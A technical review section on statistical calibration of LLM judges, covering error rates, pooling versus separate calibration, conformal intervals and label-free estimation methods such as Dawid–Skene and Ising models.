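### Confusion matrices from different pairs

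Deriu and colleagues found a different confusion matrix for each pair of systems they studied. They concluded that an evaluator has to measure a metric's errors separately for every pair, which takes more resources. They suggested that metrics favour types of output that certain systems produce.

Some of the variation must be due to chance. If 40 of the 50 human ratings for a pair of chatbots expressed a preference, two estimates of the same signal factor would differ by more than 0.1 about half the time. Chance affects the translation data less because they include 500 ratings per system.

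Chen and colleagues give the rates of two LLM judges on three comparisons with Claude Opus 4. Sensitivity applies when humans preferred Claude, and specificity when they preferred the other model. The difference between them is the lead that Claude would appear to have over an equally good opponent:

| Opponent | Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | False lead for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 | 0.74 | −5 points |
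| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.47 | +20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.50 | +31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.64 | +18 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.44 | +26 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.50 | +14 |

Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equal, and humans preferred Claude 49.6% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's error rates imply an observed win rate of about 65% for Claude. At least the direction of this difference is reliable, because this is one of the comparisons where the intervals from raw verdicts never contained the true win rate.

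The individual rates are much less certain because each row comes from one small calibration sample. GPT-5.2's rates imply that it would put Claude at 59% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its raw intervals almost always contained the true value, so its errors on the full data must have been more balanced than in the small sample.

### Judges that exaggerate the lead of stronger models

Kargi and Salinas used judge verdicts to estimate Elo ratings for 55 models and compared them with ratings from human votes. The judges mostly ranked the models correctly, but rated the weakest quarter 61 points too low on average and the strongest quarter 40 points too high. Together, these errors widen the average gap between the two groups by about 100 points. For two models 200 points apart in the human ratings, an extra 100 points would raise the stronger model's expected score from 76% to 85%.

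A side-symmetric judge would have the opposite effect, because its errors pull every score towards 50%. These judges' errors must therefore favour the stronger model on balance. Dividing the leads they report by a signal factor would exaggerate those leads further.

Kargi and Salinas think the main cause is that a verdict discards the size of the judge's preference. A judge may give the stronger model 9 points and the weaker one 8 on many prompts, which counts as a win each time. People would call many of these pairs a draw or prefer the weaker model's response. Noise in the human votes may also contribute, since random voting errors bring the models' human ratings closer together. Each comparison had only one human vote, so the study can't measure how much the voters disagreed.

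Their remedy replaces each verdict with a probability. If z is the difference between the two responses' scores, A receives

1 / (1 + e^(−βz))

of a win. They fit β to human votes that express a preference, leaving out every comparison that involves the model under evaluation. With β = 0.5, a half-point difference counts as 0.56 of a win and a four-point difference as 0.88. Averaged over the eight judges, the typical rating error fell from 45.9 to 17.9 Elo points, while the ranking hardly changed.

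The size of the score difference may matter less than this suggests. When Kargi and Salinas counted every win as 0.75 and every loss as 0.25, the average error was 17.5 points. They chose those values after seeing the results, so the comparison favors this simpler method. Still, the method halves each verdict's contribution to the net preference, whereas the channel correction would increase it.

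### Conformal intervals for a new model

The corrected ratings still differ from the human ones, and by different amounts for different models. Kargi and Salinas turn this variation into an interval with split conformal prediction:

1. For each calibration model, which has both a human and a judge-based rating, take the absolute difference between the two.
2. Divide it by the standard error of the judge-based rating, estimated by resampling that model's comparisons.
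3. Sort these ratios. For a 90% interval with n calibration models, let q be the ratio at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 27 models, q is the 26th smallest.
4. Give the new model its judge-based rating plus or minus q standard errors.

The method needs no human votes on the new model. The judge can also treat models differently, as long as the new model is exchangeable with the calibration models, meaning that it could equally well have been one of them. The 90% coverage is an average over models, so it may be lower for a particular group, such as models from the judge's own family.

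In tests on held-out models, the intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the judge, and their median width was 74 to 143 points. Coverage fell to 71% when Kargi and Salinas reused q for a newer set of Arena models, and to 82% when they reused it for a French-language platform. Recalculating q from human ratings on the new data restored coverage to about 94% in both cases. Reusing the old β worked almost as well as recalculating it.

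That result covers five judges but not the two Qwen models, whose β dropped from 0.50 and 0.60 to about 0.13 on the French data. Anyone who kept the old β for these two would have treated almost uninformative score differences as strong evidence.

### Sharing one calibration set

Fiedler studied what happens when an evaluator has human labels for an established model and uses them to correct the results of a new one. In the MMLU-Pro tests, the established model was Qwen 2.5 7B and the new one Gemma 3 12B. Here θ_A is system A's true accuracy. If the evaluator corrects A's score with rates measured on B, the estimate is off, even in large samples, by

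[θ_A × (A's sensitivity − B's) − (1 − θ_A) × (A's specificity − B's)] / J_B,

where J_B is Youden's J on B's answers.

For biology questions judged by Mistral Large, sensitivity was 0.746 on Gemma's answers and 0.988 on Qwen's, and specificity was 0.348 and 0.395. Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and J_B was 0.38, so the formula gives an error of about −46 points. The effect on the comparison was severe:

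| Subject and judge | True lead of Gemma 3 | Raw verdicts | Shared correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −15.6 to −3.0 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −10.6 to −1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +12.2 to +31.9 |

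Fiedler tested two judges on four subjects, and in all eight cases the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. In biology, the shared correction put the wrong model ahead with high apparent confidence.

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points, holding J at 0.3 for one and raising it for the other. When the gap in J reached 0.3, applying the same correction to both models gave more bias and worse coverage than no correction. PPI++, calibrated on each model separately, stayed comparatively stable throughout.

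Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the systems, but warns that a confidence interval for the difference that contains zero does not show that J is equal. In maths, the interval contained zero for both judges. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative when compared separately. Mistral Large's sensitivity in maths was 0.887 for Gemma and 0.947 for Qwen, a statistically significant difference. In engineering, its specificity also differed significantly (0.637 against 0.796), although its J did not.

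J can change little despite a serious mismatch in error rates, because it adds sensitivity and specificity, so a rise in sensitivity can cancel a fall in specificity. The error formula subtracts one difference from the other, so the effects of those same changes on the corrected score add together.

The rates from Chen and colleagues show this in a pairwise comparison. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity rises by 0.12 and its specificity falls by 0.24, so J changes only from 0.43 to 0.31. An evaluator who used the Flash rates to correct Claude's result against Pro would get

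(0.654 + 0.74 − 1) / 0.43 ≈ 0.92,

a win rate of 92% for a model that humans preferred 49.6% of the time. The exact figure depends on the small calibration samples, but a modest change in J clearly does not rule out a very large error.

### When to pool and when to calibrate separately

Pooling needs far fewer labels than calibrating each system separately. At 200 labels per system, separate calibration of 20 systems takes 4,000 labels, and every new system adds 200. Pooling also reduces the variance of the estimated error rates, so it can be more accurate even when the rates differ between systems.

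Suppose s_A − s_B varies around zero across pairs of systems, with a standard deviation of 0.10. An evaluator who assumes symmetry then makes a typical error of 0.10. An evaluator who instead estimates the difference from n decided pairs, half of them won by each system, has a standard error of about 2√(0.48/n) for a judge like the one in the example. The standard error falls below 0.10 only when n exceeds about 190. If the standard deviation across pairs of systems is 0.05, estimating gives a smaller error than assuming symmetry only when n exceeds about 770.

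The evaluator can also combine the two approaches by multiplying the estimated difference by n/(n + 190), where n is the number of decided pairs. For the 400 decided pairs in the example, this reduces the difference from 0.105 to about 0.07, and the predicted false lead from 4.7 to 3.2 points. The constant 190 depends on how much the rates vary between pairs of systems, so the evaluator needs labels on several pairs of systems to choose it.

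Kargi and Salinas found a similar trade-off when they fitted a separate β for each of 13 languages. The typical rating error changed by no more than 5 points in ten languages, but it rose from 81 to 103 points for Czech, which had only 217 prompts, and fell by 9 for Portuguese. Pooling across models also worked well, since a β fitted on five models was almost as accurate as one fitted on 44.

But separate calibration doesn't always need more labels. Fiedler also split the shared design's label budget equally between the two models and used PPI++. For maths, the estimated difference was about −1 point with either judge, and both intervals contained the true value. For biology, the estimates were too high, as with the larger budget, but they ranked the models correctly. An evaluator who can label outputs from both systems should therefore usually divide the labels between them.

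Pooling is therefore best kept for cases where a new system has few or no human labels. It is most defensible when the new system resembles those already labelled and its lead is much larger than the false leads found among them. The evaluator needs labels on the systems being compared when the two are close, when the judge has a low J, or when the judge is from the same family as one of them. Fiedler suggests measuring the rates for every system at first and sharing them only after they prove stable, which reduces the saving from pooling.

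An evaluator with human labels for several pairs of systems can test whether error rates can be pooled by correcting each pair's result with the rates from the other pairs and comparing it with the human net preference. The interval for any new pair should include the spread of the differences between the corrected and human values.

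## Can error rates be estimated without human labels?

Human labels are the most expensive part of calibrating a judge, so several researchers have tried to infer error rates from verdicts alone. Without labels, an evaluator can count how often a judge contradicts itself and how often different judges disagree. When verdicts conflict, at least one is wrong, but consistent verdicts may be wrong too. To estimate an error rate, the evaluator has to assume that errors are independent, and measurements of LLM judges mostly contradict that assumption.

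### Asking one judge twice

Suppose a judge always picks a winner, and each call is wrong with probability e, independently of every other call. Two calls on the same pair disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

D = 2e(1 − e).

If the calls disagree on 32% of pairs, e is 0.20. The equation has a second solution, 0.80, so the evaluator also has to assume that the judge is right more often than wrong.

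The estimate is too low if the judge makes the same mistake every time on some pairs. Suppose the judge is always wrong on 10% of pairs and errs with probability 0.20 on the rest. The calls never disagree on the first group, so D is 0.9 × 0.32 = 28.8%. The formula then gives an error rate of 0.17, but the true rate is 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.28.

Uneven error rates always bias the estimate in this direction. If eᵢ is the error rate on pair i, the signal factor there is sᵢ = 1 − 2eᵢ, and D is the average of (1 − sᵢ²)/2. The formula's estimate of the signal factor is therefore

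√(1 − 2D) = √(mean of sᵢ²),

which is never smaller than the mean of sᵢ. In the example it is 0.65, while the true signal factor is 0.44. An evaluator who divided an observed lead by 0.65 would report only two-thirds of the true lead. As long as repeated calls on each pair are independent, the formula gives a lower limit on the error rate.

Calling the judge more times doesn't solve the problem. After 100 calls, the evaluator may know that the judge picks A 80% of the time on one pair. But without knowing whether A is better, they can't tell whether the error rate on that pair is 20% or 80%.

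### How often do judges change their verdicts?

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare two good responses on each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of the calls differed from the judge's most common verdict on the task. The rate varied widely between tasks. Both judges exceeded 20% on eight tasks and never changed their verdict on eight or more others. The order of the responses varied at random between calls, so position bias caused some of the changes. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

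Yagubyan also calculated that a single call matched the judge's 50-call majority 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 calls matched it 95% of the time. On the 15 least stable tasks, reaching 90% agreement took 15 calls. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own usual verdict, which may be wrong. The two judges' 50-call majorities differed on 7 of the 29 tasks, and at least one judge must have been wrong on each of those seven. Their average error rate was therefore at least 12%, even after 50 calls had removed nearly all the random variation.

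Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on responses from ten models. The flip rate in this study is the probability that two runs give different verdicts, so it isn't directly comparable with Yagubyan's figure. A pair whose verdicts split 80–20 counts as 20% in Yagubyan's measure and about 32% in Ayyagari's. On the two pairwise benchmarks, the flip rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

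For Haiku, the disagreement formula would give an error rate below 0.1%. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked about 10 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. At least one of the two judges must have been wrong about each of those pairs, and Haiku's consistency is not evidence that it was right.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show that instability is uneven across comparisons. Its flip rate on Arena-Hard was 4.9%. If every comparison were equally difficult, that would mean an error rate of 2.5%, and about 23% of the comparisons would have received at least one different verdict in ten runs. Only 12.5% did, and on those comparisons two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

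Repeating calls also does little to make a leaderboard more precise. Ayyagari resampled both prompts and runs and found that, with Gemini as the judge on Arena-Hard, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models had no reliable order. The number was still six after averaging out the variation between runs and resampling only the prompts. In each of seven combinations of judge and benchmark, including the variation between runs made at most one more pair unreliable. A fixed budget is therefore usually better spent on new prompts.

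### Estimating errors from a ranking

Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, estimates a judge's error rate from the ranking its verdicts produce. Six models each compared 100 texts of five kinds, with every pair shown in both orders. A text scores +1 for beating another in both orders, 0 for a split and −1 for losing in both, and its total is its Copeland score. A judge without errors would give the 100 texts the scores 99, 97, 95 and so on down to −99. Li measures how far the actual scores are from this sequence, then simulates judges with different error rates to find which rate fits best.

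For GPT-4.1 mini on short poems, the fitted error rate was 13%. Independent errors at that rate would make its verdicts in the two orders disagree on 23% of pairs, but they disagreed on 39%, which corresponds to an error rate of 27% under the disagreement formula. Whenever the fitted error rate was below 20%, the disagreement rate was more than 2.9 times as high, although under Li's assumptions the ratio, 2(1 − e), can't exceed 2. Li takes the higher ratio at low error rates as a sign that the fitted rate measures errors better than the disagreement rate does. A more likely explanation is that the judges mostly contradicted themselves on texts of similar quality, which has little effect on the ranking.

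The method also doesn't measure whether the ranking is right. If a judge always preferred the longer poem, its scores would follow the perfect sequence and its estimated error rate would be zero.

Li's results for advertising slogans suggest that this is a serious problem. The fitted error rates of DeepSeek and Grok were at most 20%, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.30. If both had followed the same true ranking and made independent errors on 20% of pairs, the correlation would have been above 0.95. Each model seems to have applied its own fairly consistent standard.

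In a second version, Li repeats the comparisons in each order to fit separate error rates. For GPT-4.1 mini on the poems, the rates were 15.5% when the better text came first and 10% when it came second. The best-fitting values varied with the number of repeats, and Li suggests that the calls may not be independent.

### Inferring true verdicts from several judges

Different judges may make different mistakes, so agreement between them could be better evidence than one judge's agreement with itself. The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates the hidden true verdicts and the judges' error rates together, relies on such agreement. One way to fit it is to start with the majority verdict on each pair and repeat two steps:

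1. Treat the current guesses as true and calculate each judge's confusion matrix.
2. Use the matrices to recalculate how likely each verdict is to be true, giving more weight to the judges that seem more accurate.

The estimates eventually stop changing. This approach assumes conditional independence, meaning that, given the true verdict, one judge's error does not change the probability that another judge also erred.

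A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three side-symmetric judges always pick a winner and the reference has no draws. Let cᵢⱼ be the share of pairs on which judges i and j agree, minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are conditionally independent, cᵢⱼ = sᵢsⱼ, where s is a judge's signal factor. Three judges give three such equations, so

s₁ = √(c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃).

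Suppose the first two judges agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives s₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.80, so the first judge is right 90% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time and the third 70%. Two judges give only one equation for two unknowns. If we assume they are equally accurate, then s = √c, which is the formula for asking one judge twice.

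The method also works if the judges call draws, as long as the reference has none. If a judge's draws count as 0 and its verdicts for A and B as +1 and −1, c becomes the average product of two judges' verdicts, and the formula gives w − l. Since d is the judge's observed share of draws and w + d + l = 1, the evaluator can then calculate w and l. Three judges with conditionally independent errors are therefore enough to estimate both parameters of the model without human labels.

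But shared errors make the judges look more accurate than they are. Suppose the same three judges are all wrong on 10% of pairs, perhaps because a longer but worse response misleads them, and make independent errors on the rest:

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 81% | 90% |
| Second | 72% | 83% |
| Third | 63% | 74% |

In an extreme case, the judges might ignore quality and prefer longer responses. If they picked the longer one 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, deviating independently, they would produce the same agreement rates as in the first example. The formula would again give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, even if the longer response was better only half the time. The formula measures how closely each judge follows the criterion they share, and we can't tell from their verdicts whether that criterion is quality.

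Dawid–Skene also needs a large sample because it estimates many error rates. With three verdicts, it estimates six per judge, or 102 for a panel of 17. For ratings on an ordered scale, *AGORA* proves that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items as a model with fewer parameters to reach the same accuracy, even when both models are correct.

### Treating repeated calls as separate judges

Some evaluators apply a latent-class model like Dawid–Skene to repeated calls of a single judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested this with seven open models. Each model decided ten times whether each of 250 human-labeled responses matched a reference answer. The seven models, three judge instructions and two test sets gave 42 settings.

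The ten ratings of a response were strongly correlated. N ratings with correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, the same formula that applied to several comparisons on one prompt. On the test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More calls could not have raised this above 1/ρ, which is at most 2 on that test set.

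The paper fitted one latent-class model that assumes independence and another that estimates ρ. It then compared both with the error rates calculated from the human labels, which the models had not used. The total error rate is the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate:

| | Assumes independence | Estimates the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated the total error rate | 42 of 42 settings | 26 of 42 |
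| Median error in the total error rate | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 95% intervals containing the false acceptance rate (balanced set) | 0% | 90% |
| Average width of those intervals | 4 points | 53 points |

The first model failed because most responses received the same rating all ten times. If calls were independent, such consistency would be very unlikely unless the judge hardly ever erred, so the model estimated both error rates as close to zero. The second model's intervals reflect the uncertainty much better, but an interval 53 percentage points wide leaves the error rate largely unknown.

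The second model also assumes that the judge accepts correct responses more often than incorrect ones (Youden's J is positive). In seven settings this was false, and the model ranked the responses worse than chance. Even when J is positive, the model's accuracy depends heavily on its size. The average error in the estimated share of correct responses was 2.7 percentage points when J was above 0.8 and 33.5 points when it was below 0.2. An evaluator needs some labels to find out which case applies.

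### Position bias and judge discrimination

Position bias is easier to measure without labels, because the evaluator controls the order. Zhang and colleagues include it in a channel with three outcomes. Each pair has a preference θ, which is positive if A is better, and a parameter τ for how likely a draw is. When A comes first, the probabilities that an LLM judge declares A the winner, calls a draw or declares B the winner are proportional to

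e^(θ + β), e^τ and e^(−θ − β),

where β is the judge's bias towards the first response. When A comes second, β changes sign.

With θ = 0.3, τ = 0 and β = 0.5, A wins 61% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The log odds of A against B are 2θ + 2β = 1.6 in the first order and 2θ − 2β = −0.4 in the second. A quarter of their difference is β, and a quarter of their sum is θ. The draw parameter cancels out. In practice the judge returns verdicts rather than probabilities, so estimating β requires many swapped pairs.

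The model accounts for only one flaw in an LLM judge, position bias. If a judge prefers long responses in both orders, the model includes that preference in its estimate of θ, the quality of the responses. The model therefore estimates β but not the judge's w, d and l.

Zhang and colleagues' model is also not label-free, since it takes human ratings as input. Their results on news summaries show how much the hidden verdict depends on who is in the panel. They predicted the withheld ratings of three experts and five crowdworkers, with and without verdicts from GPT-4o-mini:

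| | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | 43.7% | 68.9% |
| Human ratings and GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding the LLM judge moved the inferred verdicts away from the crowdworkers' verdicts and towards the experts'. An evaluator may have good reasons to trust the experts more, but those reasons come from outside the model.

Another approach gives up on error rates and estimates only how informative each judge is. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model so that judge k prefers system i to system j with probability

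1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

Here sᵢ is the strength of system i, not a signal factor, and γₖ is judge k's discrimination. In a pool of eight judges, the estimated γ ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. If two systems differ in strength by 0.5, the least discriminating judge picks the stronger system 51% of the time, and the most discriminating judge picks it 85% of the time. The least discriminating judge has almost no influence on the fitted ranking.

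This weighting brought the ranking of 20 models from Chatbot Arena closer to the ranking from human votes. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.970 to 0.996, and GPT-4 moved from third place to first. The weighted model's confidence intervals were also 5% to 14% narrower on two datasets. In simulations, the intervals from the model that treats all judges alike became less reliable as the number of comparisons grew, because they narrowed around a biased estimate.

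The discrimination γ can't replace w, d and l in a correction. A judge that picks the weaker system may be right, because that system sometimes gives the better response. The model doesn't separate these cases from errors, and it counts a draw as half a win for each side. Xu and colleagues point out that γ measures how strongly a judge's verdicts follow the model's own ranking, not whether they are correct. If most of the panel preferred long responses, the ranking would favour verbose systems, and a judge that ignored length could receive a low γ.

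### What do draws change?

Ranking systems takes less information than estimating a judge's error rates. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies when judges' scores are enough to rank systems without any true scores. The paper assumes unlimited data and "strong constancy", which means that a judge has the same confusion matrix for every system. The judge must also become less likely to give the lowest score as the true score rises.

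With two levels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", these assumptions are enough to rank the systems. If a system is truly correct with probability π, the judge calls it correct with probability (1 − specificity) + Jπ. The evaluator doesn't know the specificity or J, so π remains unknown. But J is positive and the same for every system, so the system with the higher observed score is truly better. If the judge treats its own outputs differently, the ranking is still identifiable with at least two such judges and four systems.

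With three or more score levels, the judge's scores alone no longer determine how the systems rank. Vossler and colleagues draw the three columns of the confusion matrix as the corners of a triangle, with each system as a point inside it. Without true scores, the evaluator sees only the points. Many triangles can contain them, and some rank the systems differently. Adding judges doesn't help if the evaluator looks only at how often each judge gives each score.

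A comparison with a fixed baseline has three levels as soon as draws are possible: loss, draw and win. A constant judge is therefore no longer enough to rank systems by net preference. Side symmetry restores this ranking, because the judge then multiplies every net preference by the same w − l. It doesn't restore the ranking by win-tie rate. In this example, two different side-symmetric judges would return identical verdicts on two systems:

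| Wins, draws and losses against the baseline | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts | 35%, 30%, 35% | 45%, 22%, 33% |
| True shares if w = 0.75, d = 0.10, l = 0.15, r = 0.60 | 30%, 40%, 30% | 48%, 24%, 28% |
| True shares if w = 0.80, d = 0.20, l = 0, r = 0.40 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 52.5%, 10%, 37.5% |

System 2 has the higher net preference in both cases. But the true win-tie rates are 70% and 72% with the first set of error rates, and 75% and 62.5% with the second. The evaluator can't tell which system has the higher win-tie rate without knowing how often the judge wrongly calls a draw.

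Removing the draw option doesn't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that forced choices contain no information about the share of draws. If a judge picks A 60% of the time, the underlying shares could be 60% wins and 40% losses, or 30% wins, 50% draws and 20% losses, with the judge picking A in 60% of the draws.

The evaluator can learn more by recording which verdicts the judges gave on the same pair. Three judges with three verdicts each can produce 27 combinations, which give 26 independent frequencies. There are 20 unknowns: two true shares, plus six error rates for each judge. If the judges' errors are conditionally independent and each confusion matrix has an inverse, the frequencies determine these unknowns, but not which hidden class is a win, a draw or a loss. The evaluator can settle that by assuming the judges are usually right. Label-free estimation therefore remains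 possible when there are draws, but draws make a ranking depend on the independence assumption.

Vossler and colleagues express the evaluator's beliefs about the judges as Bayesian priors, and vary these priors to see whether the ranking changes. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the work, reports that rankings based only on LLM judges were robust on many datasets but not all. A constant confusion matrix is a strong assumption, since real judges' error rates often differ between systems.

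### Do different judges make independent errors?

Conditional independence would make even a small panel very reliable. If three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong only about 1.5% of the time. If instead all three are wrong together on 10% of pairs, and are independent and 80% accurate on the rest, about 19% of unanimous verdicts are wrong.

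The studies of shared errors discussed earlier suggest that real panels are closer to the second case. The largest panel, used by Ba and colleagues, had 17 judges. If each judge was right on 65% of the Chatbot Arena items and their errors were independent, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. It was actually right 66% of the time, so if the assumed 65% accuracy and the human votes are correct, the panel was about as accurate as a single judge.

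The formula for repeated ratings also gives a rough effective number of votes for a panel if ρ is the average correlation between judges' errors. At ρ = 0.3, a panel of 17 is equivalent to 2.9 independent judges, and an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 3.3. At ρ = 0.5, the 17 are equivalent to 1.9. But an evaluator can't measure ρ from verdicts alone, because judges agree often both when they are accurate and when they share errors.

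In Ayyagari's results on Arena-Hard, three Claude judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the fourth judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked itself higher. A latent-class model would probably estimate that the Claude judges' ranking is correct, which would be right if Gemini favoured its own answers but not if the Claude judges shared a mistake. Ayyagari suggests that the disagreement could come from self-preference or from differences in how judges treat answers cut off by a length limit.

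Balasubramanian and colleagues replace conditional independence with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. In a simple version, let y be +1 if A is truly better and −1 if B is, and code each judge's verdict vᵢ in the same way. The probability of a set of verdicts is then proportional to

exp( Σ hᵢyvᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ ),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The parameter hᵢ measures how strongly judge i follows the truth, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ (unrelated to Youden's J) measures how much judges i and j tend to agree for other reasons. When the evaluator compares the two possible values of y, the couplings cancel, so the best way to combine the verdicts is still a weighted vote. Judges that mostly copy one another have a small h and receive less weight than their individual accuracies would suggest.

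This model can represent shared errors, but estimating them without labels is harder. A panel of 17 judges has 136 couplings, and both the couplings and the hidden truth can explain why judges agree. If any two judges agree on 74% of pairs, they could each be right 85% of the time with independent errors, or they could be right only half the time and share a preference unrelated to quality. To choose between these explanations, the evaluator has to restrict the couplings in advance or obtain some reference verdicts.

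### What a few labels can add

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* also measured how much a small number of labels helps. In three settings where J was about 0.16, the model's estimate of the share of correct responses without labels was off by 28.6 percentage points on average. With labels for 5% of the responses (five to seven responses), the error fell to 3.0 points. Labelling randomly chosen responses would help less, because the researchers chose the labelled responses to match the true proportions of correct and incorrect ones.

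The labels did not help the model identify which of the other responses were correct. With 5% labelled, 6 of the 15 fits in these settings ranked the responses in reverse, because there were too few labels to show reliably whether the judge was better or worse than chance. Where J was about 0.6 or 0.9, the estimates made without labels were already within 2.5 points of the truth, and adding labels changed them little.
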